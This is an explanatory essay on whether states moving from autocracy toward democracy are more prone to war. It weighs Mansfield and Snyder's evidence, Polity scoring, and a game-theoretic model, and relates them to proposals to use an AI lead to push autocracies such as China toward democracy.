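# The war-proneness of democratizing states and the use of an AI advantage to change autocratic regimes

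## What is a democratizing state, and why does its risk of war matter for plans about AI?

A democratizing state is one whose political institutions are moving from autocracy toward democracy, even if it never becomes a democracy. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s over whether such states are unusually prone to war. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002), hold that they are, and that most of the danger comes after a state has left autocracy and before it has become a stable democracy. Critics reply that the statistical evidence for this depends on a handful of cases.

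For most of its history, the dispute over whether democratizing states are prone to war was about American foreign policy. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some people in the field, most prominently Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, want democracies to use a lead in AI to coax or pressure autocracies toward democracy. If such a policy worked, more states would go through democratization, including some large ones with nuclear weapons.

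### The Polity scale

Most statistical studies of democratization and war use the Polity scale, which gives each state a yearly score from -10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* covers independent states with at least 500,000 people from 1800 to 2018. Most of the studies count in "country-years", each of which is one state in one year.

The score is a country's democracy index minus its autocracy index, each of which runs from 0 to 10. Coders judge how the country picks its chief executive, what limits that person faces, and how freely political groups may compete. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* lists the points for each judgment. A state gets up to 4 democracy points for constraints on the executive (the full 4 if the legislature is at least the executive's equal), up to 3 for open competition among parties, and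 up to 3 for choosing the executive by election. It gets up to 3 autocracy points for an unchecked ruler, up to 4 for restricting and repressing political participation, and up to 3 for choosing the ruler through a closed process. Neither index includes coded data on civil liberties.

Mansfield and Snyder classify a state that scores above 6 as a democracy and one that scores below -6 as an autocracy, a regime whose rulers face neither competitive elections nor strong institutional limits. States that score from -6 to 6, inclusive, are mixed regimes, which the literature also calls "anocracies". A mixed regime may have real parties and a lively parliament, but a monarch, a general or a ruling party can overrule both. The Center for Systemic Peace suggests slightly different cutoffs, which count a state that scores exactly 6 as a democracy and one that scores exactly -6 as an autocracy.

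An invented state, Marovia, shows the arithmetic.

| Year | What happens in Marovia | Democracy points | Autocracy points | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A party committee picks the leader, who faces almost no checks; the party bans and jails its opponents | 0 | 8 | -8 | Autocracy |
| 4 | The party legalizes its rivals and holds a flawed election, which hostile factions contest | 3 | 2 | +1 | Mixed regime |
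| 12 | Marovians elect their president freely, and parliament is the president's equal | 9 | 0 | +9 | Democracy |
| 20 | The president sidesteps parliament, and party competition hardens into factional struggle | 6 | 1 | +5 | Mixed regime |

In year 4 Marovia makes an incomplete transition, from autocracy to a mixed regime. In year 12 it makes a complete transition, to full democracy. A direct move from autocracy to democracy would also have counted as complete. In year 20 Marovia goes from democracy back to a mixed regime, which Mansfield and Snyder call an incomplete autocratic transition.

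Mansfield and Snyder compare a state's category at the start and end of a five-year interval, then check whether an external war breaks out in the following year, to see whether these moves are linked to war. An external war is one that a state fights abroad, against another state or a non-state opponent such as a colonial uprising. Marovia's incomplete transition in year 4 therefore counts as recent for any war that starts in years 5 to 9. From year 10, Marovia is classed as a mixed regime with no recent change, though its score is still +1.

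Under this method, if Marovia had reached full democracy in year 6, a war in year 5 or year 6 would still have followed an incomplete transition. "Incomplete" in this literature means "not there yet", so it covers states on their way to full democracy as well as states that are stuck. A country avoids the category only if it crosses the whole middle of the scale between one yearly score and the next.

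The scores are also less precise than they look. When the Polity IV Project had separate coders score 148 countries that had gone through no regime change between 1998 and 1999, half of the scores matched exactly and another 45 differed by one point, but 17 differed by more than two. A disagreement of a point or two hardly matters for a country in the middle of a category, but it can create a spurious transition for a country at -7. Mansfield and Snyder recognize the problem and report that moving the cut-offs to 5 and -5, and then to 4 and -4, changed their results only modestly.

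Another problem is that very different regimes can have the same score. A state with five democracy points and five autocracy points scores 0, and so does a state with two of each. This matters because the theory is about states in the middle of the scale. The Polity IV Project itself describes that middle range as "somewhat muddled" and advises researchers to test the democracy and autocracy indexes separately.

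### Being in the middle, getting there, and passing through

People who say "half-democracies are dangerous" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Marovia in year 10 *is* a mixed regime. Its rules have been the same for six years, its politicians know how to work them, and Mansfield and Snyder's argument gives no reason to think it especially prone to war. Their theory is about changes from one category of regime to another, and they say it does not cover changes within a category.

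Marovia in year 5 has just changed from an autocracy to a mixed regime. Mansfield and Snyder think this is the most dangerous condition, especially where government institutions are weak. Their examples include Prussia and then Germany under Bismarck, France under Napoleon III, and Serbia before the Balkan Wars. Some of these look odd as examples of democratization because the category requires only that a regime has stopped being a full autocracy on the Polity measures. Argentina entered it shortly before the Falklands War, before anyone had voted, because the press was freer and parties were newly legal.

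Marovia in year 13 has just become a *full democracy*. For such states, Mansfield and Snyder expect at most a modest rise in the risk of war, which should fade quickly as democracy becomes established. Their main example is Turkey, which returned to elected government in 1973 after a military takeover and invaded Cyprus in 1974. Whether Turkey counts as a newly completed transition depends on the dataset. In *Episodes of regime transformation* (2023), Maerz, Edgell and colleagues compared four datasets on regime change and found that only Polity codes a Turkish coup of the early 1970s as a return to non-democracy. In the other three, Turkey was a democracy throughout those years, so it had no transition to complete.

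Marovia in year 21 has *slid back*. Mansfield and Snyder do not expect this to raise the risk of war, reasoning that leaders who are shutting the public out of politics gain less from stirring it up. The Center for Systemic Peace gives a current example in a note on its home page, outside the released data, which puts the United States' Polity score at 0 from January 20, 2025, a fall of eight points. Under the weights in the Polity IV manual, seven of those points come from the judgment that the president's authority had become unlimited, so a reader who rejects that judgment should reject most of the fall. A state moving out of autocracy could have the same score, but the theory would make the opposite prediction about its risk of war.

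Plans to democratize autocracies aim for full democracy, but in most cases they would first produce a state that has just become a mixed regime. Studies that compare settled mixed regimes with settled autocracies are therefore of limited help in judging these plans.

### The democratic peace

Established democracies rarely or never go to war with each other, but by most counts a democracy is about as likely as any other state to be in a war.

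Few findings in international relations have held up as well as the democratic peace. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, repeat the common description of it as the closest thing the field has to an empirical law, and they test how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain it away. Politicians have relied on it too. Bill Clinton cited it in his 1994 State of the Union address as a reason to support democratization abroad, and George W. Bush's case for the war in Iraq rested partly on the hope that a more democratic Middle East would make the United States safer.

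But the democratic peace finding covers pairs of states that are both already stable democracies, with voters who can remove a reckless government and a press that can tell them it is reckless. A state in transition has these things only in part or not at all, so the finding does not cover it. Its neighbors may not be democracies either. If Marovia becomes a model democracy beside three autocracies, the finding gives no reason to expect peace between Marovia and those neighbors. One can consistently believe that a world of mature democracies would be more peaceful and that the way there is violent. Mansfield and Snyder believe both, and their later chapter, *Turbulent Transitions* (2007), adds that states in what they call the "rocky transition" do fight wars against democracies.

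### The argument in premises

Put together, these pieces make an argument against using AI to change autocratic regimes, or at least against doing so without great care:

1. A lead in AI can move autocracies toward democracy.
2. Many such moves stall before they reach full democracy.
3. Stalled or half-finished transitions raise the risk of war.
4. So a plan to democratize autocracies with AI may raise the risk of war before it lowers it.

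Nobody has yet shown the first premise to be true. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a hoped-for sequence in which the democracies secure a lead in AI, trade its benefits for non-aggression, and use the same technology to break through censorship, after which better-informed Chinese citizens carry out democratic reforms themselves. The earlier steps, deterrence and trade, would leave the regime in Beijing as it is, and a reader could support them without taking any view on democratization. The premise concerns the later steps, breaking through censorship and the reforms that are meant to follow. Amodei, who wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), has since used blunter language. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he favors using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The section "What has been proposed for using an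 AI advantage against autocracies?" covers his and others' proposals, and "What happens when outsiders bring about the change of regime?" covers the record of earlier attempts to change regimes from abroad.

The second premise has better evidence. Maerz and colleagues searched every country from 1900 to 2019 for periods when an autocracy became substantially more open, and found 371 with a known outcome. Of these, 145 (39%) ended in democracy. Another 123 reversed, 87 settled into autocracies that hold multiparty elections, and 16 came close to democracy but collapsed before a first free election. Most therefore failed to produce democracy, and reversal was more common than stalling partway.

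These episodes do not match the Polity categories exactly. Maerz and colleagues use a different index, which runs from 0 to 1, and an opening large enough for their list may leave a country below -6 on the Polity scale. Their figures also do not separate reforms that began at home from reforms that came about under foreign pressure. The question about outsiders covers whether outside pressure improves or worsens the odds.

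The argument depends most on its third premise, which is the one scholars dispute. In a simple count by Maerz and colleagues, almost 9% of the openings since 1946 that failed to produce a democracy included a conflict between states, against 4% of those that succeeded. This evidence is only suggestive, because the count leaves out autocracies that never opened, which are the natural comparison for anyone deciding whether to push one to open. In some cases, the war may also have wrecked the reform rather than the other way round.

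The more careful statistical studies disagree. In *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009), Narang and Nelson argue that the link between incomplete democratization and war depends entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. In *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions* (2009), Mansfield and Snyder restate their claim for both international and civil war, but only for countries that lack the institutions to sustain democratic politics. Four later sections examine this claim. "Why might a state become more warlike on the way to democracy?" covers the reasoning, "What did the statistical evidence for the danger show?" and "Does the finding hold up when others re-examine it?" cover war abroad, and "Does democratization bring civil war and ethnic conflict?" covers war at home.

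The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same countries. The danger that Mansfield and Snyder describe is greatest where the central government is weak and the rules of political competition are unclear. The autocracies that matter most for an AI strategy are China and Russia, and it is an open question whether either would enter a transition in that condition, or whether the shock of losing an AI race would put it there. The section "Would an AI-assisted transition in China or Russia follow the past pattern?" addresses this.

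The words "before it lowers it" also imply a comparison between a dangerous decade of transition and an indefinite future alongside autocracies that have powerful AI of their own. A plan that raises the risk of war for ten years could still be the safer choice, or it could lead to a war so destructive that no safer period follows. The section "Can a transition be made safer, and what does waiting cost?" discusses this tradeoff. In 2007, long before anyone proposed using AI for this purpose, Mansfield and Snyder wrote that pushing a nuclear-armed great power like China to democratize was "like spinning a roulette wheel".

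## Why might a state become more warlike on the way to democracy?

Mansfield and Snyder argue that opening up politics gives leaders reasons to stir up nationalism well before it gives voters the means to punish them for it. Some steps in their explanation leave clear traces in the history of a war, but others happen in private, and a historian would need letters or minutes to find them.

### From reform to war, step by step

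When an autocracy opens up, groups that had no say in politics start making demands almost at once. The parties, courts, legislatures and independent newspapers that handle such demands in a mature democracy take much longer to build. Mansfield and Snyder take the idea of this gap between demands and institutions from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and they base the rest of their argument on it. If they are right, the gap should be visible before anyone talks of war. More people should be voting, marching and joining parties while the parties splinter and coalitions struggle to govern.

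The measure of institutional strength is an index called domestic concentration, which runs from 0 to 10. It rises when fixed rules govern political competition and the choice of leader, but also when the leader faces few constraints and local governments have little independence. A strong parliament and powerful provinces therefore lower a country's score. The index reflects how firmly the central government is in control better than it reflects whether the courts and newspapers work.

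Reform also threatens people who did well under the old regime, such as army officers, landowners and firms that profit from empire. They now need popular support, but a government fully accountable to voters might cut their budgets or tariffs, so they seek mass support without giving voters real control. Bismarck and his successors in Germany used colonial and military issues to rally middle-class and rural voters against the working class, while the Kaiser, not the elected parliament, still appointed ministers. Ambitious newcomers have a similar incentive, and in their 2009 restatement Mansfield and Snyder name rising as well as declining elites. Speeches can't establish that elites promote nationalism to keep power, because a politician who sincerely fears a neighboring country gives the same speeches as one who wants to protect his own position. Private papers in which members of the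 old elite discuss that motive would be better evidence.

Nationalism suits a narrow group because it lets the group claim to rule in the people's name and treat its opponents as friends of the enemy. Mass nationalism was weak at the start of the French Revolution, but the leaders of the republican factions soon found that they could not survive politically without talk of war and treason, and the factions' newspapers spread it. Nationalist claims are hard to rebut where a few owners control the news. In Weimar Germany, most smaller towns got their news from a wire service whose owner, a former director of the Krupp steel company, led the largest nationalist party. To confirm that leaders used nationalism this way, a historian would have to show that alarm about a foreign enemy grew faster than the danger itself, and that politicians and newspapers led public opinion rather than followed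 it.

Once several such groups share power, they can logroll, which means that each group backs what the others want most in return for their support for what it wants most. The coalition can end up with more commitments abroad than the country can safely carry. Taxpayers, consumers and conscripts bear the burden. They could vote such a coalition out in a mature democracy, but they have no reliable way to do so in a half-reformed state. A group's support for a policy is evidence of a logroll only if the group would otherwise have ignored or opposed that policy.

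Leaders can then lose control of the feelings they have stirred up. If a government has told voters for years that enemies surround the country, a rival can ask why it is doing so little about them, and the government must take a harder line or look less patriotic than the rival. This is called nationalist outbidding, and the best evidence of it is a leader who privately wants to back down but is afraid to.

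Divided authority makes the resulting disputes harder to settle. When a chancellor and a general staff each conduct something like a foreign policy, other governments cannot tell whose threats to believe or whose promises will last. Evidence of this would mostly be in the archives of foreign governments that received conflicting messages and misjudged the state because of them.

### Germany before 1914

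Imperial Germany fits these steps more closely than the other cases. Aristocratic landowners supported the battle fleet that industry wanted, and big business supported the high farm tariffs that the landowners wanted. This bargain, known as the "marriage of iron and rye", is a logroll in the strict sense, since each side supported a policy that mainly benefited the other.

Middle-class nationalist groups such as the Navy League then tried to outbid the government's nationalism. They argued that if enemies really did encircle Germany, as its rulers claimed, the rulers' feeble policies were endangering the nation. They wanted the old elite to make way for people who would reform the army and use coercion to break up the alliance of France, Russia and Britain. The government tried to win back nationalist prestige by provoking crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. The crises only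 pushed Germany's rivals closer together and, Mansfield and Snyder think, pushed German leaders toward a preventive war. There is also some evidence that foreigners were unsure who was in charge. In July 1914 a senior Austrian asked who ruled in Berlin, Chancellor Bethmann or Moltke, the chief of staff.

But Germany is weaker support for the theory than it looks. Mansfield and Snyder take the iron-and-rye bargain from a book Snyder published in 1991, four years before the two first reported that democratizing states were more likely to go to war. The theory may have grown partly out of German history, in which case we would expect it to fit.

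The German case also falls well outside the five-year window in Mansfield and Snyder's statistics, because by 1914 Germany had been a mixed regime for decades. Their earlier work allowed for much longer delays and traced British enthusiasm for the Crimean War in 1854 to the Reform Act of 1832. They still think such long periods are valid for some cases but now consider them too imprecise for systematic tests. If their account of Germany is right, either nationalist politics can take a generation to produce a war, or a half-democratic state can be dangerous without any recent change.

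### Chile in 1879

The War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Peru and Bolivia over nitrate deposits, began much sooner after a reform. In 1874 Chile gave the vote to all male property owners. Parties began to court a larger electorate, and the government had to defend its policies in Congress and in public. On the Polity measures, these changes moved Chile from autocracy to a mixed regime. Its institutions were also weak. It scored 3 for domestic concentration, compared with an average of 5.6 in Mansfield and Snyder's sample.

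In 1879 a severe slump brought unemployed workers into Chile's capital while the country was arguing with Argentina over the Straits of Magellan. Crowds protested against the Argentine negotiator's statements, and the Conservative opposition called President Aníbal Pinto's policy cowardly. Bolivia, expecting this quarrel to keep Chile busy, sharply raised taxes on Chilean nitrate companies in the Atacama Desert. Mining interests planted pro-war stories in the press, and the parties, which faced congressional elections that year, needed an issue to use against Pinto. He had avoided war with Argentina and hoped to avoid war with Bolivia too. The historian William Sater, whom Mansfield and Snyder quote, judged that Pinto could not avoid this war and remain president.

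Outbidding is easy to see in this story, since rivals accused a reluctant president of weakness before an election. The other steps are harder to find. Mansfield and Snyder identify no declining elite that turned to nationalism to save itself. The nitrate companies were protecting an investment, as companies do under any kind of regime, and nobody in the account trades one policy for another. Bolivia misjudged Chile because Chile was distracted, not because different people in Santiago were telling it different things. Chile also had a material grievance, which might have led an autocratic government to war too.

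### Turkey and Cyprus in 1974

Turkey differs because its 1973 transition was complete, according to the Polity data. Mansfield and Snyder expect complete transitions to be most dangerous in countries that have alternated between military rule and elections. There, officers want to show that they act for the people, and civilians that they are firm on security, so both appeal to nationalist opinion. Mansfield and Snyder also put Pakistan, which fought India in the Kargil War of 1999, in this group.

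Rapid but uneven growth in the 1960s brought new interest groups into Turkish politics and fragmented the party system. After a period of military rule that began in 1971, the 1973 elections produced a coalition between Bülent Ecevit's social democrats and Necmettin Erbakan's Islamists, who agreed on almost nothing except taking a firm line on Cyprus and defying American pressure over it. The army, which was still influential, distrusted both leaders. Both had also seen Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel fall from power, largely because American pressure had deterred him from invading Cyprus in 1967.

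In 1974 Greek nationalists overthrew the elected government of Cyprus as a step toward uniting the island with Greece. By then the Turkish press, much of it allied with political parties, was publishing a great deal of nationalist writing. The Turkish politicians Ecevit and Erbakan each knew that if he held back, he would lose power to the other or to the army, and Turkey invaded.

Mansfield and Snyder think that Turkey's invasion of Cyprus illustrates virtually all of their themes. Turkey did have a splintered party system, a partisan press and leaders who feared looking weak. But the coalition parties did not have to trade support over Cyprus, because both wanted the same thing. The transition of 1973 did not create the pressure to invade either, since that pressure had ruined a prime minister years earlier. Mansfield and Snyder concede that Turkey might have invaded under a different regime.

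The crisis also began partly in Athens. Greek officers had seized power in 1967 to stop democracy from taking hold, and by 1973 they were splitting over whether to allow a constitutional republic. The hard-liners, who were autocrats afraid of democratization rather than leaders of a democratizing state, pressed for union with Cyprus. They argued that this national question was urgent enough to justify continued military rule.

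All three of these accounts come from the researchers who proposed the theory. They offer Chile and Turkey as illustrations and use statistics to test the theory. A fair test by case study would also need to include countries that began democratizing with weak institutions, faced a similar provocation and stayed at peace.

### Desperate leaders and tempting targets

Another explanation, which political scientists call "gambling for resurrection", fits the Greek hard-liners better. A leader who expects to lose office has little more to lose if a foreign confrontation goes badly and may stay in power if it goes well, so he will accept odds that a secure leader would refuse. The public also knows less than he does about how bad the odds are, which helps him.

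This is one of several theories in which governments seek conflict abroad to solve problems at home. The simplest version is that a common enemy unites a divided country. Research suggests that this works only if the country was already fairly cohesive, the threat seems to endanger everyone, and people blame foreigners for the conflict instead of their own leaders. Another version, from the political scientist Alastair Smith, is that struggling governments seek foreign successes to prove their competence. Mansfield and Snyder doubt that this explains much about democratizing states, which are not good at picking wars they can win easily and with few losses. They find gambling more plausible and include it in their own theory, arguing that incomplete transitions in weak states produce frightened elites who still have enough influence over the press to make a reckless policy look sensible.

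The two explanations still differ. If only fear of losing office matters, the risk of war should rise under any insecure leader, including an autocrat or someone dismantling a democracy. That leader should also want the confrontation. Pinto did not, so Chile is a case of outbidding, not gambling.

Another possibility is that democratizing states fight because they look weak. Reform may disrupt a country's government and army, and a neighbor may attack while the disruption lasts. If so, democratizing states should mostly be the targets of attacks, and the attacks should come soon after the change. An abrupt shift toward autocracy should also be dangerous, since it can be just as disruptive, but Mansfield and Snyder find little sign that it is.

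Mansfield and Snyder also looked at which states started interstate wars, and repeated the analysis with regime change measured over every interval from one to ten years. Incomplete transitions had a statistically significant link to starting a war only at intervals of seven to ten years. They suggest that politicians need this time to spread nationalist ideas, and point out that a predatory neighbor would probably have struck sooner. Complete transitions had a significant link only at intervals of one and two years, which matches what happened in Turkey. Among states that fought in interstate wars, those with an incomplete transition were not significantly more likely to have been the target.

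These results count against the idea that democratizing states are only victims of attack, but they fit Mansfield and Snyder's theory imperfectly. At the five-year interval Mansfield and Snyder use for their main results, incomplete transitions have no significant link to starting wars. Domestic concentration made no detectable difference to who started wars, although weak institutions are central to the theory. They also argue that a neighbor may attack a democratizing state because its nationalism looks threatening, as may have happened to Iran in 1980, so an attack on such a state can be consistent with the theory. They accept that evidence about who starts wars is not an adequate test of the theory on its own.

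### A model in which stable half-democracies are dangerous

*Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011) offers an explanation based on a game between the leaders of two countries. In this explanation, nobody deceives the voters and no regime needs to be changing.

Each leader chooses to be aggressive or peaceful without knowing what the other will do. Aggression can mean anything from building weapons to invading. If both are peaceful, everyone gets 0. Aggression costs *c*, but gains μ if the other side is peaceful. A country that stays peaceful while the other is aggressive loses *d*, which is larger than μ. The cost *c* varies from person to person, and a leader knows his own but not his opponent's.

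People whose *c* is below μ are hawks, who favor aggression whatever the other side does. People whose *c* is above *d* are doves, who favor peace even under attack. Everyone in between, including the median citizen, wants to match the other side. These preferences are enough to produce a spiral of fear. Hawks are sure to be aggressive, so a leader who is nearly a hawk becomes aggressive in case he is facing one, which gives slightly more peaceful leaders a reason to be afraid. Baliga and colleagues call this "Schelling's dilemma", after the economist Thomas Schelling.

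Once both leaders have acted, each citizen supports his leader only if he thinks the leader made the right response to what the other side did. If both leaders made the same choice, each has the support of at least half of his citizens and stays in office. A leader who was aggressive toward a peaceful neighbor has only the hawks behind him, and one who was peaceful toward an aggressor has only the doves. Baliga and colleagues assume that there are more hawks than doves, and they define regimes by how much support a leader needs:

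- A dictator can survive with only the doves behind him, so he never loses office.
- The leader of a limited democracy can survive on the hawks' support but not on the doves', so he loses office only if he is peaceful toward an aggressor.
- The leader of a full democracy needs the median citizen, so he loses office whenever he fails to match the other side.

Let *R* be the value of staying in office and *p* the chance that the other leader is aggressive. A leader chooses aggression if his own cost *c* is below a threshold that depends on his regime. The table gives the threshold for Marovia's leader under each regime, using the invented values μ = 20, *d* = 60 and *R* = 10.

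| Marovia's regime | Threshold for aggression | If *p* = 0.25 | If *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | μ + *p*(*d* − μ) | 30 | 50 |
| Limited democracy | μ + *p*(*d* − μ) + *pR* | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| Full democracy | μ + *p*(*d* − μ) + *pR* − (1 − *p*)*R* | 25 | 55 |

A higher threshold means more leaders would choose aggression, and the limited democracy has the highest threshold in both columns. Its leader fears looking weak, as a full democracy's leader does, but doesn't share the fear of starting a needless fight. The full democracy is the most peaceful of the three when its neighbor is probably peaceful, but it becomes more aggressive than a dictatorship once *p* passes one half. In the full model, where each leader's choice affects the other's, two full democracies are the most peaceful pair. Turning either country into a limited democracy raises the chance of conflict, whatever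 regime the other has.

The result depends on the assumption that hawks outnumber doves. If doves were more numerous, their support would be enough to keep a leader in the middle range in power, but the hawks' support would not. By the same reasoning, limited democracies would then be the most peaceful regimes. Baliga and colleagues defend the assumption as reasonable given earlier research, but they do not measure it.

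In an earlier presentation of the work, Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2007) give the "Pastry War" of 1838–1839 between France and Mexico as an example of conflict between two limited democracies. France forced Mexico to repay its debts. Mexico's president lost power in the crises that followed, while the French king kept his throne.

### Testing the model on disputes from 1816 to 2000

To test the model, Baliga and colleagues looked at which pairs of states got into new militarized disputes, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. They counted Polity scores from -3 to 3 as limited democracy, a narrower range than Mansfield and Snyder's -6 to 6. Their main analysis has 40,786 observations, each of one pair in one year, and about 5% include a new dispute. They compared each pair with itself at other times, which controls for lasting features such as distance or an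 old enmity.

Two limited democracies were more likely to get into a dispute than any other pair of regimes. Baliga and colleagues used two other methods to estimate the size of the difference. Changing both states from limited democracies to dictatorships cut the likelihood of a dispute by about 35% on one method and 59% on the other.

The result is much less clear when a limited democracy faces another kind of regime. In the main estimates, a limited democracy and a dictatorship were about as likely to get into a dispute as two dictatorships, and a limited democracy was slightly less likely than a dictatorship to get into one with a full democracy. The model predicts that the limited democracy would be more likely to get into a dispute in both comparisons. One of the alternative methods, which also compares different pairs with each other, shows more disputes when a limited democracy faces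 a dictatorship. For anyone who hopes to open up a single autocracy among others, that pair matters more than the pair of limited democracies that produced the main finding.

Most of the support also comes from before 1945. The estimates for 1946 to 2000 are in the same direction, but most are too uncertain to rule out chance, partly because few states counted as limited democracies during the Cold War. The pattern returned after 1984, in a much smaller sample, and was weaker again after 1989.

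Even full democratization may do little to reduce a country's disputes with autocratic neighbors. By one set of estimates, a dictatorship that became a full democracy was about 90% less likely to have a dispute with another full democracy, but only about 12% less likely to have one with a dictatorship.

### Who starts the war, and does change itself matter?

The four explanations lead to different expectations about who starts a war and how long the danger lasts.

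| Explanation | Who starts the war? | Does a recent change of regime matter? | When does the danger pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist competition (Mansfield and Snyder) | Often the democratizing state, though an alarmed neighbor may strike first | Yes, if it is toward democracy, above all where institutions are weak | When institutions catch up with participation |
| Gambling for resurrection | The state whose leader is about to lose office | Only if it makes the leader insecure | When the leader is secure or gone |
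| Weakness | A neighbor | Yes, in either direction | When the state recovers its strength |
| Limited democracy (Baliga and colleagues) | Either side, since both leaders choose at once | No | When the country leaves the middle of the scale |

To test directly whether change matters, Baliga and colleagues repeated their analysis with Mansfield and Snyder's measure of a recent incomplete transition. When they defined limited democracy as a score from -3 to 3, these transitions were associated with fewer disputes, and pairs of limited democracies were still the most dangerous. When they widened the range to -6 to 6, recent transitions were associated with more disputes, though the link was barely significant, and some of the differences between pairs of regimes were no longer significant. They conclude that the data can support either idea, depending on where one draws the line between regimes.

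This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mansfield and Snyder, who expect transitions to be most dangerous where institutions are weak. The measure of recent change does not account for institutional strength, so it may obscure a strong effect in states with weak institutions if the effect elsewhere is small. Most disputes also never become wars. When Mansfield and Snyder looked at wars, they found that settled mixed regimes were not significantly more likely than stable democracies to enter one on any measure.

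The two explanations have different implications for a country that opens up but then stays only half-democratic. If Mansfield and Snyder are right, it should become safer as its politicians and institutions adjust to the new rules. If Baliga and colleagues are right, the danger lasts as long as the country remains half-democratic. Their longest-lasting example is Ecuador, a limited democracy for 114 of the years between 1854 and 1971, which repeatedly fought Peru over a mountain border. The conflict turned especially violent in the late 1930s and early 1940s, when both countries were limited democracies. That looks more like a permanent danger than a passing one, although the lasting border dispute could also explain it.

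## What did the statistical evidence for the danger show?

In *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995), Mansfield and Snyder reported that states moving toward democracy were substantially more likely to enter external wars than states whose regimes had stayed the same or become more autocratic. People have since quoted very different figures for the gap. In *Nations In Transition*, a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, Appel (2011) printed a letter from a reader who objected to the claim that new democracies are ten times more likely to go to war than stable autocracies. Citing a graph from the version of the study in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, the reader put the increase at about 60% and added that the finding was much weaker for the larger interstate wars.

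The 60% figure is second-hand, and because wars are rare, it means only a small absolute increase in risk. If a state has a 2.5% chance of entering a war in a given year, a 60% increase raises that chance to 4%.

Critics objected most that Mansfield and Snyder had looked for wars over periods so long that a reform at the beginning could hardly have influenced foreign policy at the end. If Marovia stopped being an autocracy in year 4, for example, a war in year 12 would still count as following that reform under a ten-year window. By then Marovia might have a different government, different parties and a different quarrel with its neighbors. A longer window is more likely to include a war, but it is harder to argue that the reform had anything to do with it.

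The early work also left out several important causes of war and did not establish which democratizing states were dangerous, as its authors later acknowledged.

Several other researchers tested the claim in the late 1990s, and some rejected it. Mansfield and Snyder replied that these tests measured different things. Some counted any movement toward democracy, including small reforms inside an autocracy. Others looked only at countries that went all the way from autocracy to democracy, or counted minor disputes instead of wars. The reply is fair, but it also narrowed the claim. By 2002 Mansfield and Snyder attributed the danger mostly to incomplete transitions in states with weak institutions, rather than to democratization in general.

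### How the 2002 study worked

Mansfield and Snyder's new study covers every state that the Correlates of War Project, a standard database of wars, lists as a member of the international system between 1816 and 1992. Their main model uses 9,229 country-years. For each one, they recorded whether the state entered a new external war that year and whether its regime had changed category over the five years ending the year before.

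The researchers used the one-year gap because a war can also change a regime, for example by giving a government reasons to centralize power. If they had measured regime change and war in the same year, they might have mistaken an effect of war for a cause of it. In their 2007 chapter, Mansfield and Snyder report that they also tested for this reverse effect and found that war had very little influence on whether countries began or completed democratic transitions.

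The study uses logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors raises or lowers the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Doubling the odds of a rare event nearly doubles its probability.

The model also controls for four other things that might explain why a state went to war:

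- whether the state was a major power;
- whether it was in a civil war the year before;
- how evenly the major powers shared the world's military and industrial strength;
- how long it had been since the state last entered a war.

Major powers were three to four times more likely than other states to enter a war. Wars were also more common when strength was spread evenly among the major powers, and moving from the least even distribution on record to the most even raised the risk by a similar amount. Civil war made no statistically significant difference.

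The 9,229 country-years hold less information than a reader might expect, because one transition can appear in five consecutive years of data and most country-years contain neither a recent transition nor a new war. Mansfield and Snyder adjust their margins of error for the grouping of the data, but this cannot add cases of states that began to democratize and then went to war.

### The index of domestic concentration

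The biggest change from the earlier work was that the new study took account of institutional strength. It measured this with the index of domestic concentration, built by the political scientists who developed the Polity data. A country scores higher on the index if it has settled political rules and a firm central government, if its chief executive comes to power through set procedures or a competitive election, and if that person does not depend on a junta, cabinet or similar group for authority. A well-organized autocracy can therefore earn points for its procedures, as a democracy can for its elections.

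The concentration score and the Polity score depend on some of the same judgments. When a country opens up by giving its parliament power over the ruler, its Polity score goes up and its concentration score goes down. This overlap could have made it impossible to tell the two effects apart, but the correlation between concentration and either kind of democratic transition was small, usually well below 0.10.

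The timing of the measure matters more for anyone who wants to use the result as a guide. Mansfield and Snyder take the concentration score from the year before a possible war, which is usually after the transition has begun, so it describes the state that came out of the reform. An autocracy that firmly controls the country might score 7 before it opens up and 3 afterward, and the model would count it as a weak state.

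The model is also difficult to apply to a present-day country, because the user first has to work out that country's score on the index. The index belongs to Polity II, the edition of the data that ends in 1986, and the Polity researchers did not update it in later editions.

### What an incomplete transition adds to the risk

The table gives the predicted chance that a state enters an external war in a given year. The predictions are for a state that is neither a major power nor in a civil war, at a time when strength is spread among the major powers about as evenly as it was on average. Mansfield and Snyder give predictions only for the range of scores within which a war began, so the table has gaps at scores of 1 and 7. The last column follows from their coefficients.

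| Domestic concentration | Chance of war after an incomplete transition | Chance of war after a complete transition | Odds after an incomplete transition, relative to no transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.2% | – |
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.9% | 5.2 times |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.6% | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.7 times |
| 7 | 1.0% | – | 0.4 times |

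The coefficients also imply that a state with no recent regime change has a risk of about 2.4% a year, whatever its concentration score.

To see where the last column comes from, let *c* be the concentration score. Logistic regression works with the natural logarithm of the odds, and an incomplete transition changes that logarithm by

2.683 − 0.515*c*

At *c* = 2 this is 2.683 − 1.030 = 1.653, which multiplies the odds by *e* to the power 1.653, or about 5.2. A risk of 2.4% means odds of about 0.024, so the new odds are about 0.127, a probability of 11.3%.

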